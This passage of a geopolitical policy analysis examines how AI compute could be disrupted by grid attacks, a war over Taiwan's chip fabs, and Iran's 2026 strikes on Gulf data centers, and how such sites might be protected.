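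Harm to civilians, however, makes attacking the grid riskier. A blackout stops water pumps, heating and traffic lights, and in extreme weather it kills people. The victim's leaders would be under great pressure to respond and would have no reason to limit their response to the attacker's data centers. Washington, which has not ruled out nuclear retaliation for a severe cyberattack, might also misread the attack. If the power failed near both a large AI campus and a naval base, it could not easily tell whether Beijing wanted to delay a training run or was about to invade Taiwan.

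An attack on a remote campus with its own power plant would not cut off electricity to nearby residents, so it might bring milder retaliation than an attack on the public grid. On-site power would make the campus harder to disable by accident or through the grid, but it would also remove one reason for a rival not to attack it.

So far, deterrence seems to have kept China from using its access but not from trying to gain it. Volt Typhoon's intrusions go back to mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley 2026). China may be holding back because it fears retaliation, or simply because the crisis it is preparing for hasn't come. The group's recovery after the American crackdown is mildly reassuring in one respect, because hackers who can rebuild what they lose have less reason to use it early in a crisis. But setting up new relay devices is easier than getting back into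 a utility that has thrown them out, so some of the pressure to act early remains.

A defender can make an attack less tempting by recovering quickly. Geller (2026) reports in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* that American cyber policy has shifted from prevention toward resilience in recent years. For AI compute, resilience means spare power transformers, fuel contracts and practice moving work between regions, all of which also help after a storm.

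### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and drive harmful currents through long power lines. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away.

Experts disagree about what an electromagnetic pulse would do to a modern grid. A commission set up by Congress warned of a blackout lasting months or longer, and in 2017 its chairman told lawmakers that up to 90% of Americans could die within a year. A 2019 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, found that one high-altitude nuclear explosion could black out several states but would probably destroy few large transformers. Supporters of the commission accused the institute of playing down the danger. Very little test data is public, so outsiders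 can't settle the dispute, and the effect on AI data centers is even less certain.

The dispute matters less for deterrence than the fact that the attack requires a nuclear weapon. A state would have to detonate one over its rival's territory, and the rival would probably respond as it would to any other nuclear attack.

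## Taiwan's chip factories and the silicon shield

Unlike a blackout, a war over Taiwan would leave most chips already in data centers running, but it would cut off the supply of new ones to both the United States and China. The "silicon shield" is the claim that this dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack.

### Where AI chips come from

Two steps in making an AI accelerator happen mostly in Taiwan. First, a chip factory, or fab, builds billions of transistors on a disc of silicon and cuts the disc into chips. Manufacturers name each generation of this process after a number of nanometers (nm). The numbers no longer measure any part of the chip, but smaller numbers mean newer generations. The second step is advanced packaging, which an accelerator needs in order to work. Another plant mounts the chips beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base of very fine wiring.

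According to *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), Taiwan makes about a fifth of the world's semiconductors but has 90–92% of the capacity to make logic chips, the kind that compute, below 10 nm. The higher figure comes from an industry study of capacity in 2019, so it may be a little out of date, and it includes phone and laptop processors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) also does most of the packaging for AI chips, and Nvidia uses about 60% of TSMC's capacity for its main packaging method, according to Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*. Much of the new packaging capacity is going to the small city of Taibao, where one of the world's largest packaging bases is replacing sugarcane fields, according to Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

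TSMC is also building in Arizona and Japan. The table draws on a transcript of its October 2026 earnings call from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, later news, and a July schedule in Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The packaging date comes from Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

| Plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Producing since late 2024 |
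| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Installing machines; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm or newer | Machines due to arrive from September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Arizona, fifth fab | 2 nm or newer | Construction began on December 4, 2026 |
| Arizona, packaging | – | Due to start by 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 |

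TSMC's Arizona operation is years behind its fabs in Taiwan, which began making 3 nm chips at the end of 2022. The lag matters less for AI because Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a 4 nm process that the first Arizona fab can already run. But until packaging plants open in the United States, most Blackwell chips made in Arizona have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use them.

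Taiwan's share will fall slowly, because TSMC is expanding at home too. In October it told investors that it would build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, so about 70% of the new plants would be in Taiwan. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, from July, Arizona should have around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and newer once the company finishes the fabs it had announced by then. Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026) reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, pledged another $100 billion on December 4, on top of $265 billion. Formal statements from TSMC and the US government that day still gave the total as $265 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026).

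### If the factories stopped

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, deliveries of new chips would continue briefly, since TSMC's inventory at the end of September equaled 82 days of output, though much of it was presumably unfinished chips in Taiwan. Once the inventory ran out, the stock of AI chips outside China would almost stop growing.

The existing stock of chips would shrink only later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that data centers replace their chips and servers every three to six years. They do this largely because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so in a shortage they would keep the old ones running longer. A one-year halt in production would therefore mostly limit growth, while a halt of five years or more would also reduce the compute each country already has. A long halt is plausible, since TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three years to build, even in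 peacetime and with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan.

But as in the simulated loss of chip supply, even a long halt would do little to stop an AI project already close to success.

### The shield, premise by premise

The journalist Craig Addison made "silicon shield" the title of a 2001 book, and Taiwan's president at the time, Tsai Ing-wen, popularized it in 2021. The argument has four premises:

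1. China needs chips made in Taiwan.
2. A war would stop production.
3. The United States needs the chips too, and would therefore defend Taiwan.
4. Beijing expects these losses and cares enough about them to hold back.

The silicon shield combines two deterrents, the harm to China's own economy and the prospect of fighting the United States. INS MAG's *Taiwan's £7.5tn secret weapon is disintegrating* (2026) mentions both. Even if the United States stayed out of a war, China would still lose its Taiwanese chips.

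**China's need for the chips** has been harder to judge since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Hart reports that the controls stop TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies. Those companies turn to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Hart places SMIC's best stable process one or two generations behind TSMC's, but the gap looks more like three, because SMIC's process roughly matches TSMC's 7 nm, and TSMC has since moved to 5 nm, then 3 nm, then 2 nm.

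But China still uses many Taiwanese chips. By ChinaTalk's estimates, legal imports, smuggled chips and machines rented abroad make up 68% of the compute available to Chinese users, and TSMC presumably made nearly all of those chips. Huawei also got many TSMC-made parts for its own accelerators through an intermediary before Washington closed that route. Outside AI, China needs Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and factory equipment. Its need for them in AI is smaller than it would be without export controls, and will keep shrinking if SMIC improves.

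An invasion of Taiwan would almost certainly stop chip production, because fabs need steady electricity, very pure water, imported chemicals and constant support from foreign equipment makers. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave its fabs "not operable". A blockade could also stop production without damaging the fabs, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates about half its electricity. China could also lift a blockade once it got what it wanted.

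Smaller attacks might not affect the fabs. If China seized Kinmen, a Taiwanese island a few kilometers from the Chinese coast, TSMC could keep making chips as before, and the silicon shield would give Taiwan no protection.

Taiwan's chips give the United States the strongest reason to intervene during a blockade, since breaking one could restore the supply. If an invasion stops production whatever the United States does, American forces can't save the chips by joining the war. Dependence on the chips then gives the United States a good reason to threaten intervention beforehand but a much weaker one to carry out the threat. It might still fight to keep TSMC's engineers and machines out of Chinese hands, to reassure Japan and other allies, or because Taiwan is a democracy.

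Some Americans reject the idea altogether. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that guarding TSMC's plants can't justify war with a nuclear-armed China. He suspects that TSMC's American investments may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure Washington's protection.

The American Civil War also counts against this premise. In 1861 the leaders of the Confederacy, the slave states that had left the United States, expected Britain to support them because its mills ran on their cotton. Britain used up its stocks, bought more cotton from Egypt and India, and stayed out. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) draws the comparison but notes that the Confederacy withheld cotton on purpose, while Taiwan's influence comes passively from its place in other countries' supply chains. Advanced chips are also much harder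 to replace than cotton. Still, dependence led Britain to look for other suppliers, as the United States is doing now.

Beijing's motives for seeking control of Taiwan are mostly not economic. China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC was founded in 1987 and did not invade then either, so the long peace is weak evidence that chips prevent an invasion. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) use "cost of restraint" to mean how bad the existing situation looks to the state one hopes to deter. They think that cost is rising for China as people in Taiwan identify less with the mainland. A government that believed it was about to lose Taiwan for good might accept a deep recession to prevent it.

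China's leaders also care about growth and stability at home, and they have been patient before. In 1975 Mao Zedong told the American diplomat Henry Kissinger that Taiwan could return in a hundred years. Beijing would probably see the loss of the chips as one of several reasons against a war, and a weaker one than the risk of losing it.

### How export controls change the incentives

If export controls already keep the best AI chips from China, China loses less than the United States when the factories stop. The controls could therefore weaken the shield and even give China a reason to want the factories shut.

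The following example uses mostly invented numbers. The United States starts with 75 units of compute and China with 14, roughly their percentage shares of the world total in 2025. Over the next year, the United States would add 75 units, 71 of them from Taiwan. China would add 4 units from domestic chips, plus any Taiwanese chips that get past export controls.

| Controls | Taiwanese chips reaching China | US and China after a year, factories running | US and China after a year, factories stopped | Ratio of US to Chinese compute |
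|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 16 | 150, 34 | 79, 18 | 4.4 → 4.4 |
| Partial | 4 | 150, 22 | 79, 18 | 6.8 → 4.4 |
| Complete | 0 | 150, 18 | 79, 18 | 8.3 → 4.4 |

If Taiwan's chip production halts under loose export controls, the United States and China both lose 47% of the compute they would have had, so the relative American lead stays the same. Under complete controls, the United States still loses 47% while China loses nothing. Tighter controls increase the American lead in peacetime, but all of that increase depends on Taiwan, so they also widen the gap between the two countries' exposure to a halt.

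The example favors China in one respect, because Chinese chipmakers use foreign machines, spare parts and memory that would be hard to get during a war. If they could add only 1 unit instead of 4, the United States would lead by 5.3 to 1 after the factories stopped. Even at 4.4 to 1, China would be far behind, and the improvement would have come with a war, sanctions and the loss of chips for the rest of its economy. Nobody has shown publicly that Chinese leaders reason this way.

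So the controls are unlikely to cause an invasion by themselves. They matter more once a crisis or war has begun for other reasons, because China would then have less reason to spare the fabs. Washington could restore some of that reason by letting China buy more chips, but this would have a major drawback. In the example, going from complete to loose controls nearly doubles China's peacetime compute.

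### "Broken Nest"

In "Broken Nest," McKinney and Harris proposed making the loss of the factories certain if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. They doubted that the United States could still prevent an invasion from succeeding, so they proposed deterrence by punishment, without an American threat to go to war. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to win within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

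McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan and the United States plan to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invades. Taiwan would announce this in advance and might build an automatic mechanism triggered by an invasion. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to TSMC's engineers and prepare to evacuate them. Taiwan could also aim missiles at SMIC's plant in Shanghai, and the United States would lead sanctions on chip exports to China. McKinney and Harris compare the plan to Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that Germany needed.

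They didn't expect any single punishment to be enough, so their package also included guerrilla resistance in Taiwan and a warning that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. In return, Washington would assure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

Taiwanese officials disliked the idea of destroying the fabs. In 2022 National Security Bureau head Chen Ming-tong said there was no need to, because a captured TSMC couldn't operate without foreign equipment such as ASML's. The following year, after an American congressman mentioned blowing up TSMC, Defense Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate it.

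Americans criticized the article too. Eric Chan contacted the journal that published it to disagree on many points, according to the US Army War College's *Broken Nest China and Taiwan Part 2*, an interview with Roger Cliff, who studies China's military strategy. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and argues that a chip embargo would be better. The missile objection isn't very persuasive for a short war, which Taiwan would have to fight with weapons it already had. An embargo is a less drastic threat, but the United States has since imposed much of one, so it has less left to threaten.

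Credibility is a bigger problem, because destroying its most valuable industry would not help Taiwan win while it was still fighting, and its people would need the jobs if it lost. Automating the destruction would remove the temptation to back out, but a false alarm or a hacker could set it off in peacetime. Remote shutdown may be a safer way to deny China the fabs. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan.

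Chen's objection is strong because most invasions would stop production without explosives. The plan would add most to deterrence if Beijing expected a quick victory with little damage and hoped to negotiate with foreign suppliers afterward.

The threat is also weaker now where AI is concerned. McKinney and Harris called TSMC China's most important chip supplier and cited an estimate that China made only 6% of the chips it used, but they wrote before the 2022 export controls. Carrying out the plan today would still badly damage Chinese industry, but it would probably harm American AI more than Chinese AI. Beijing would know that an American president might therefore try to stop Taiwan from going through with it.

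### Moving production abroad

*Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?* (Lomberg 2025) reports that in September 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed Taiwan to move half of its chip production to the United States or risk losing American protection. Under a trade agreement the two governments signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in the American semiconductor and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit (Stimson Center, *All-In on AI*). The United States cut its tariffs on Taiwan to 15%.

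Taiwan's policy is to let TSMC expand abroad without giving up its lead at home. In July its investment regulator approved $20 billion for the company's Arizona expansion (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). But the government has planned tighter export controls on its newest manufacturing processes, and officials have called moving 40% of capacity to the United States "impossible" (Penchan, *Silicon Shield*).

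Critics in Taiwan fear that each fab in Arizona gives the United States less reason to defend the island. Li (2025) reported such fears about TSMC's March 2025 plan in *TSMC chip plans in US fuel China security fears in Taiwan*. Hsu (2022) had already warned that Taiwan would lose its shield if TSMC diversified too far. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues instead that tying Taiwanese production into the American economy gives Washington more reason to prevent any disruption. Goldstein agrees that the investments could draw the United States in, but he regards this as a danger.

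The critics' fear seems exaggerated for the next several years. Even with 30% of TSMC's newest capacity in Arizona, the United States would lose the other 70% in a war, which is more than enough to make it care. The Arizona fabs will probably also depend on TSMC's researchers and suppliers in Taiwan for some time. The critics have a point in the longer run, but only to the extent that chips would have brought American forces into a war.

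Fabs outside Taiwan also reduce what China could gain by attacking the island, if its government sees an attack partly as a way to slow American AI. Suppose the United States in the earlier example could get 25 of its 75 new units from outside Taiwan, instead of 4. With complete controls, stopping Taiwan's factories would then cut the American lead from 8.3 to 5.6, rather than to 4.4.

### A dangerous window?

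Moving the industry takes years, and a state that expects a change to hurt its position may strike before it happens. This is the commitment problem behind many preventive wars. Whether the Arizona plants create this pressure depends on what Beijing wants.

If Beijing wants Taiwan itself, it should wait. By the 2030s the United States will depend less on the island, SMIC will probably be better, and China's armed forces may be stronger. On this view, the risky years come after chip production has moved away from Taiwan. If Beijing mainly wants to slow American AI, it should act sooner, while nearly all the leading chips still come from Taiwan. A leader who expected AI to become decisive before 2030 would have the strongest reason to act early, since few of the new fabs will be running by then.

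Beijing's desire for Taiwan itself is much older and better documented, so the new plants probably give it more reason to wait than to hurry. But China might attack sooner if it thought that Taiwan was moving toward formal independence or was about to become much better armed. McKinney and Harris also discuss reasons well beyond chips that deterrence is decaying in *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, a ChinaTalk interview about their 2024 monograph *Deterrence Gap*.

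The United States could make the next few years safer by working on chip packaging as well as fabs. If war came in 2027, Arizona might be producing thousands of wafers a month while few places outside Taiwan could package them into working accelerators.

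## American AI data centers in the Gulf states

American companies are choosing to build new AI data centers within Iran's range, whereas Taiwan's chip factories are already within China's range and can't be moved quickly. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia lie just across the Persian Gulf from Iran, and both want to host AI compute on a scale that only the United States and China have now.

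### Why American companies build there

In the United States, a new data center can wait years for a grid connection. Brookings adds that some counties have temporarily banned new ones and that several states are considering wider bans. The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy, fast permits and state investment funds that will pay for construction. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) exaggerates in saying that no other class of investor is spending $30–50 billion to build a single gigawatt, since, according to Haranas, Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure. But in many Gulf deals the host state provides the capital, so the American partner has much less to lose.

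Soliman also stresses the Gulf's location. A signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the American East Coast. The shorter delay helps with live conversation, but an AI agent that works on a task for ten minutes gains almost nothing from it.

Washington also wanted to keep the Gulf's AI industry away from China. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, it announced agreements with both Gulf states. The larger one, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), provides for a five-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and run it with American partners. Only the big American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computers, and the UAE promised strict measures to keep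 the technology from reaching anyone else.

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States in return for Nvidia chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). The controlling owner of G42, an Emirati AI company, is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, also had to phase out Huawei equipment. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026) calls these conditions a "loyalty test".

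The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports that Humain plans more than six gigawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia, though Soliman gives its 2030 target as 1.9 gigawatts.

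The Abu Dhabi campus alone could noticeably raise American exposure. Epoch AI's data imply that American AI compute now uses very roughly 24 gigawatts (plausibly 14 to 37). Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would equal less than 1% of that, the whole first phase about 4%, and the full campus about 20%. The real share would be lower, because the United States will keep building at home and some of the campus will serve Emirati customers.

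### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. RUSI calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

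AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify how data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. But NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* cites legal researchers who point out that American rules keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases unless someone grants an exception. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew what ran in the buildings. It suggests Iran also wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and to make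 ordinary people feel the war.

On March 11 a missile hit a building in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. The Jerusalem Post describes the building as the bank's data center and says the bank pays most of the salaries of Iran's armed forces. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reports that the strike destroyed the building, which Iranian officials called a bank branch. American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. There is no public evidence that they were retaliating for the attacks on Amazon, and the bank's role in military pay would have been a sufficient reason for the strike.

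Iran's military command said the missile strike on a Bank Sepah branch in Tehran gave it a "free hand" against economic targets, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026). The Iranian news agency Tasnim then published a list of possible targets that included the regional offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Tasnim gave the war's expansion into "infrastructure warfare" as the reason for the list, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*.

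On March 31 Iranian state media threatened a longer list of American companies, including Apple, Meta, Oracle, Intel, IBM, Cisco, Dell and Palantir. NDTV cites reports of another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day, and an Iranian claim to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai the day after that. Damage to a second group of Amazon data centers in Bahrain that month took the whole region offline.

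Also in April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It showed a map with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location had not been public. Reuters' sources confirmed that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but fighting resumed in July. On July 21 the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify this claim, according to *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) that the IRGC described the attack as a response to American strikes on the construction site of an Iranian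 nuclear power plant.

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS gave up in September on recovering some of its customers' data. At the time, AWS was still working on two of its three UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

### Choosing targets in a war already under way

Iran was already under attack when it struck Amazon's data centers in March. The strikes are therefore good evidence of what a state at war may choose to hit, but not that exposed data centers tempt a state to start a war. The hardest premise to support in the case for striking is that the harm from a war would be bearable, and Iran hardly had to consider it.

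Iran was also the more exposed side, measured only by the share of each side's compute that the other could reach. American forces could reach any data center in Iran, while Iran could reach only the small part of American compute in the Gulf. Iran attacked anyway, since it had little AI compute to lose. Threatening Iranian data centers could not have deterred it, and the United States was already carrying out most of the other threats it might have made.

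It is unclear how much Iran cared about data centers specifically. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE sites deliberately, because Shahed drones are accurate enough to hit a large building and Iran had been hitting other targets fairly precisely. The researcher whose article NDTV published suspects that the sites were targets of convenience because they were large, fragile and had no air defenses of their own. Both could be right. According to Soliman, 150 Iranian ballistic missiles and 253 drones had got through by May 6. Only about four weapons, or around 1% of that total, are known to have hit or damaged data centers by then. This suggests that data centers were a low priority, although air defenses may have stopped other weapons aimed at them.

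The strikes are also weak evidence of how far an attack could delay AI development. They damaged sites in general cloud regions that Amazon opened in 2019 and 2022, before the boom in AI data centers, and there is no public sign that any major training run stopped. The long outage is more informative, but it may partly be Amazon's choice, since the company has little reason to install new servers while Iran might strike again. A damaged data center can therefore stay closed as long as the war might resume, even if repairs would take only a few months.

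### Whether Iran scared off investors

Soliman argues that Iran wanted to make investors doubt the Gulf and that it failed. The region still has its money, energy and location. He notes that Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar, and that the UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "not hedging". He also argues that threats can strengthen a state's commitment to an industry, as they did with Ukraine's arms makers and Taiwan's chip factories.

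These comparisons are weak. The war gives Ukraine's arms makers a customer, whereas a bank that rents servers in Bahrain can rent them elsewhere. China has threatened Taiwan's factories for decades but has never hit one. Soliman was also writing in May, before the fighting resumed and before Amazon admitted it could not recover its customers' data. He acknowledges that some American companies were waiting to see how the war ended.

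The main evidence for lasting damage is Amazon's experience. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that in September Amazon told customers to leave the affected regions and gave no date for recovery. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the outage as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions. Daniel Benaim, a former American official now at the same institute as Soliman, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens.

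So far the evidence supports Soliman's view that the Gulf states will keep building. State-backed companies kept working at the Abu Dhabi site, and Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September. But the Gulf governments were the least likely to withdraw, because they had staked their economic plans on AI. A better test is whether American companies put their own money and their best chips there after 2026, and it is too early to know. Even if they do, Iran may have raised the cost of every gigawatt, since builders now also have to pay for protection and insurance.

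### From one campus to many sites

The UAE started reconsidering its plan soon after the strikes began, six people familiar with the project told Reuters. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. The first phase would go ahead near the air base, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Officials were considering putting part of the rest in underground halls and the most sensitive data inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Reuters could not determine how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost.

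G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned but that the details were "subject to continuous review". Both accounts can be true if the first phase continues while officials redesign the rest. In late October the company's chief executive still described the project as a five-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due to operate before the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

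If the UAE split the four gigawatts beyond the first phase equally among eight sites, destroying one would eliminate 10% of the planned total. But Iran can reach the whole country, and the mountains in the north are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. The UAE would also have to divide its air defenses among more places. Dispersal therefore helps most when a few drones get past air defenses, as in March, and less against a long campaign.

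Iran's strikes forced the UAE into an expensive redesign, but if the UAE completes it, Iran will have less to gain from attacking any one site.

### Tripwire or hostage

An American AI campus might protect Abu Dhabi by acting as a tripwire, like the small garrison the United States kept in West Berlin during the Cold War. The garrison could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but killing its soldiers would probably have brought the United States into a war. Brookings warns that if training clusters that are slow to replace became concentrated abroad, Washington might take on additional commitments to defend them. The UAE would welcome such a commitment, and a reliable one could discourage Iran from attacking without provocation.

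An adversary could also threaten the same campus to gain leverage over the United States. Iran has no practical way to bomb Texas, but it can hit American computers in Abu Dhabi or Bahrain. An attack there might kill few or no Americans, and a president would be under less pressure to retaliate than after an attack on American soil. China could benefit without taking part in the attack, and might quietly supply Iran with satellite images or drone parts if it wanted to slow American AI. This is speculation, but China would not have that option if the computers were in Ohio.

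The 2026 war gives the tripwire argument little support, though it was not a fair test. A tripwire is supposed to deter an unprovoked attack, and Iran was retaliating. American troops were also already stationed in the Gulf, so data centers added little to Washington's stake in the region. When the United States resumed bombing in July, its military command did not mention Amazon and said the aim was to stop attacks on commercial shipping.

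The hostage argument fits the events better, but Iran gained little from holding the data centers hostage. Its April threat against Stargate UAE did not stop the United States from resuming strikes three months later. But the cluster had no working capacity at the time, and the Amazon sites were a tiny part of one company's business. A threat to a finished campus with a fifth as much compute as the United States has today would be much harder for an American president to ignore.

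If the campus grows that large, both effects will strengthen, because the value that gives Washington a reason to defend it also gives Iran a reason to threaten it. Which effect matters more depends on who is considering starting a war. The campus may deter Iran from starting one, but it also gives the United States a reason not to. The host states might welcome that restraint on the United States. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Gulf states had not explicitly endorsed the 2026 war and had privately expressed concerns about it. For Washington, however, the restraint would mean that Iran, a regional power with almost no AI industry, had gained some influence over when the United States could use force.

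### Training and serving customers

The danger depends heavily on what the Gulf data centers are used for. Serving customers is a better reason to build there than training models, because nearby users get faster responses and losing a site would not delay the developer's next model.

AI training gains almost nothing from being near users. Brookings describes it as far less tied to location, so a developer with enough power at home can train there. If a developer trains in the Gulf because only the Gulf has a gigawatt to spare, an attack could stop a run that no other site has room for. Gulf sites are cheaper but more exposed to attack, as forward bomber bases were in the 1950s.

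The public plans mostly describe serving customers. In its announcement, the Commerce Department emphasizes that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, and G42's chief executive talks about exporting AI services. But Soliman expects a five-gigawatt cluster to train frontier models too, and a site built for one purpose can often serve the other. The planned network of smaller sites would be better suited to serving customers than to a single enormous training run, so the redesign may push the Gulf toward serving customers, which is the safer use.

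Amazon's losses exposed a remaining weakness in serving customers. A model's weights are easy to copy abroad, but customers' records may not be, particularly if a government requires companies to keep data inside its borders. RUSI argues that the strikes undermine the case for such rules. Estonia has avoided the problem by keeping backups of government data in a "data embassy" abroad, and Ukraine kept its digital services running under Russian bombardment with the help of foreign cloud companies. A Gulf state that wants its AI services to survive another war may have to host part of them outside the Gulf.

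## Protecting data centers against missiles and drones

The UAE is considering both burying and dispersing its AI campus, but each option has drawbacks. The best protection also depends on the weapon. Small drones carry a few kilograms of explosive and must take off fairly close to the target. The Shahed drones that hit Amazon's data centers carry roughly 50 kilograms and can fly well over 1,000 kilometers. Many ballistic missiles carry half a ton or more and arrive at several times the speed of sound.

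Campuses in the Gulf face all of these weapons. A campus in Texas is out of range of nearly all conventional missiles, but an attacker could launch drones from nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at their bases with more than 100 small drones that it had smuggled into the country in trucks. China's largest sites would have to survive American cruise missiles and heavy bombs.

### Walls, roofs and spare equipment

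Most data centers are lightly built, with much of their cooling equipment on the roof or just outside. Their security is mainly meant to keep out intruders. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, reports that many data centers spend 5% or less of their construction budget on physical protection, and some spend less than 1%. The association's members sell such protection, so they have an interest in calling this too little. Even 1% of the $40 billion typically spent on a one-gigawatt campus is $400 million.

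Ukraine has tried several levels of protection on its electrical substations. Baskets of stone and earth around a transformer stop flying fragments. Concrete shelters can protect it from drones, and Ukraine has also worked on much heavier structures meant to withstand missiles. Each level costs far more and takes longer to build than the one before.

A data center has a much larger area to cover than a transformer. The Stargate campus in Abilene has about 370,000 square meters of buildings. If they were all one story high, a concrete roof one meter thick would need 370,000 cubic meters of concrete. At an assumed $1,000 per cubic meter, the concrete would cost $370 million, about 1% of the price of a gigawatt campus. The roof would also weigh nearly 900,000 tons, so the walls and foundations would have to be much stronger and would cost more. An owner could afford this in a new building but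 would struggle to add it to an existing one.

Cooling equipment needs a constant flow of outside air, so concrete can't fully enclose it and spares are the better protection. Engineers usually install a few extra chillers in case some fail at random, but an explosion can destroy several neighboring units at once. Spreading the units around the site and storing replacements elsewhere would help against any weapon.

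### Burial and the heat limit

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily. A one-gigawatt site turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so it has to get rid of about a billion joules every second. Rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb that much, so water or air has to carry it to the surface.

Water absorbs about 4,200 joules per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. If it warms by 10 degrees on its way through the site, the flow must be

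1,000,000,000 ÷ (4,200 × 10) ≈ 24,000 kilograms per second.

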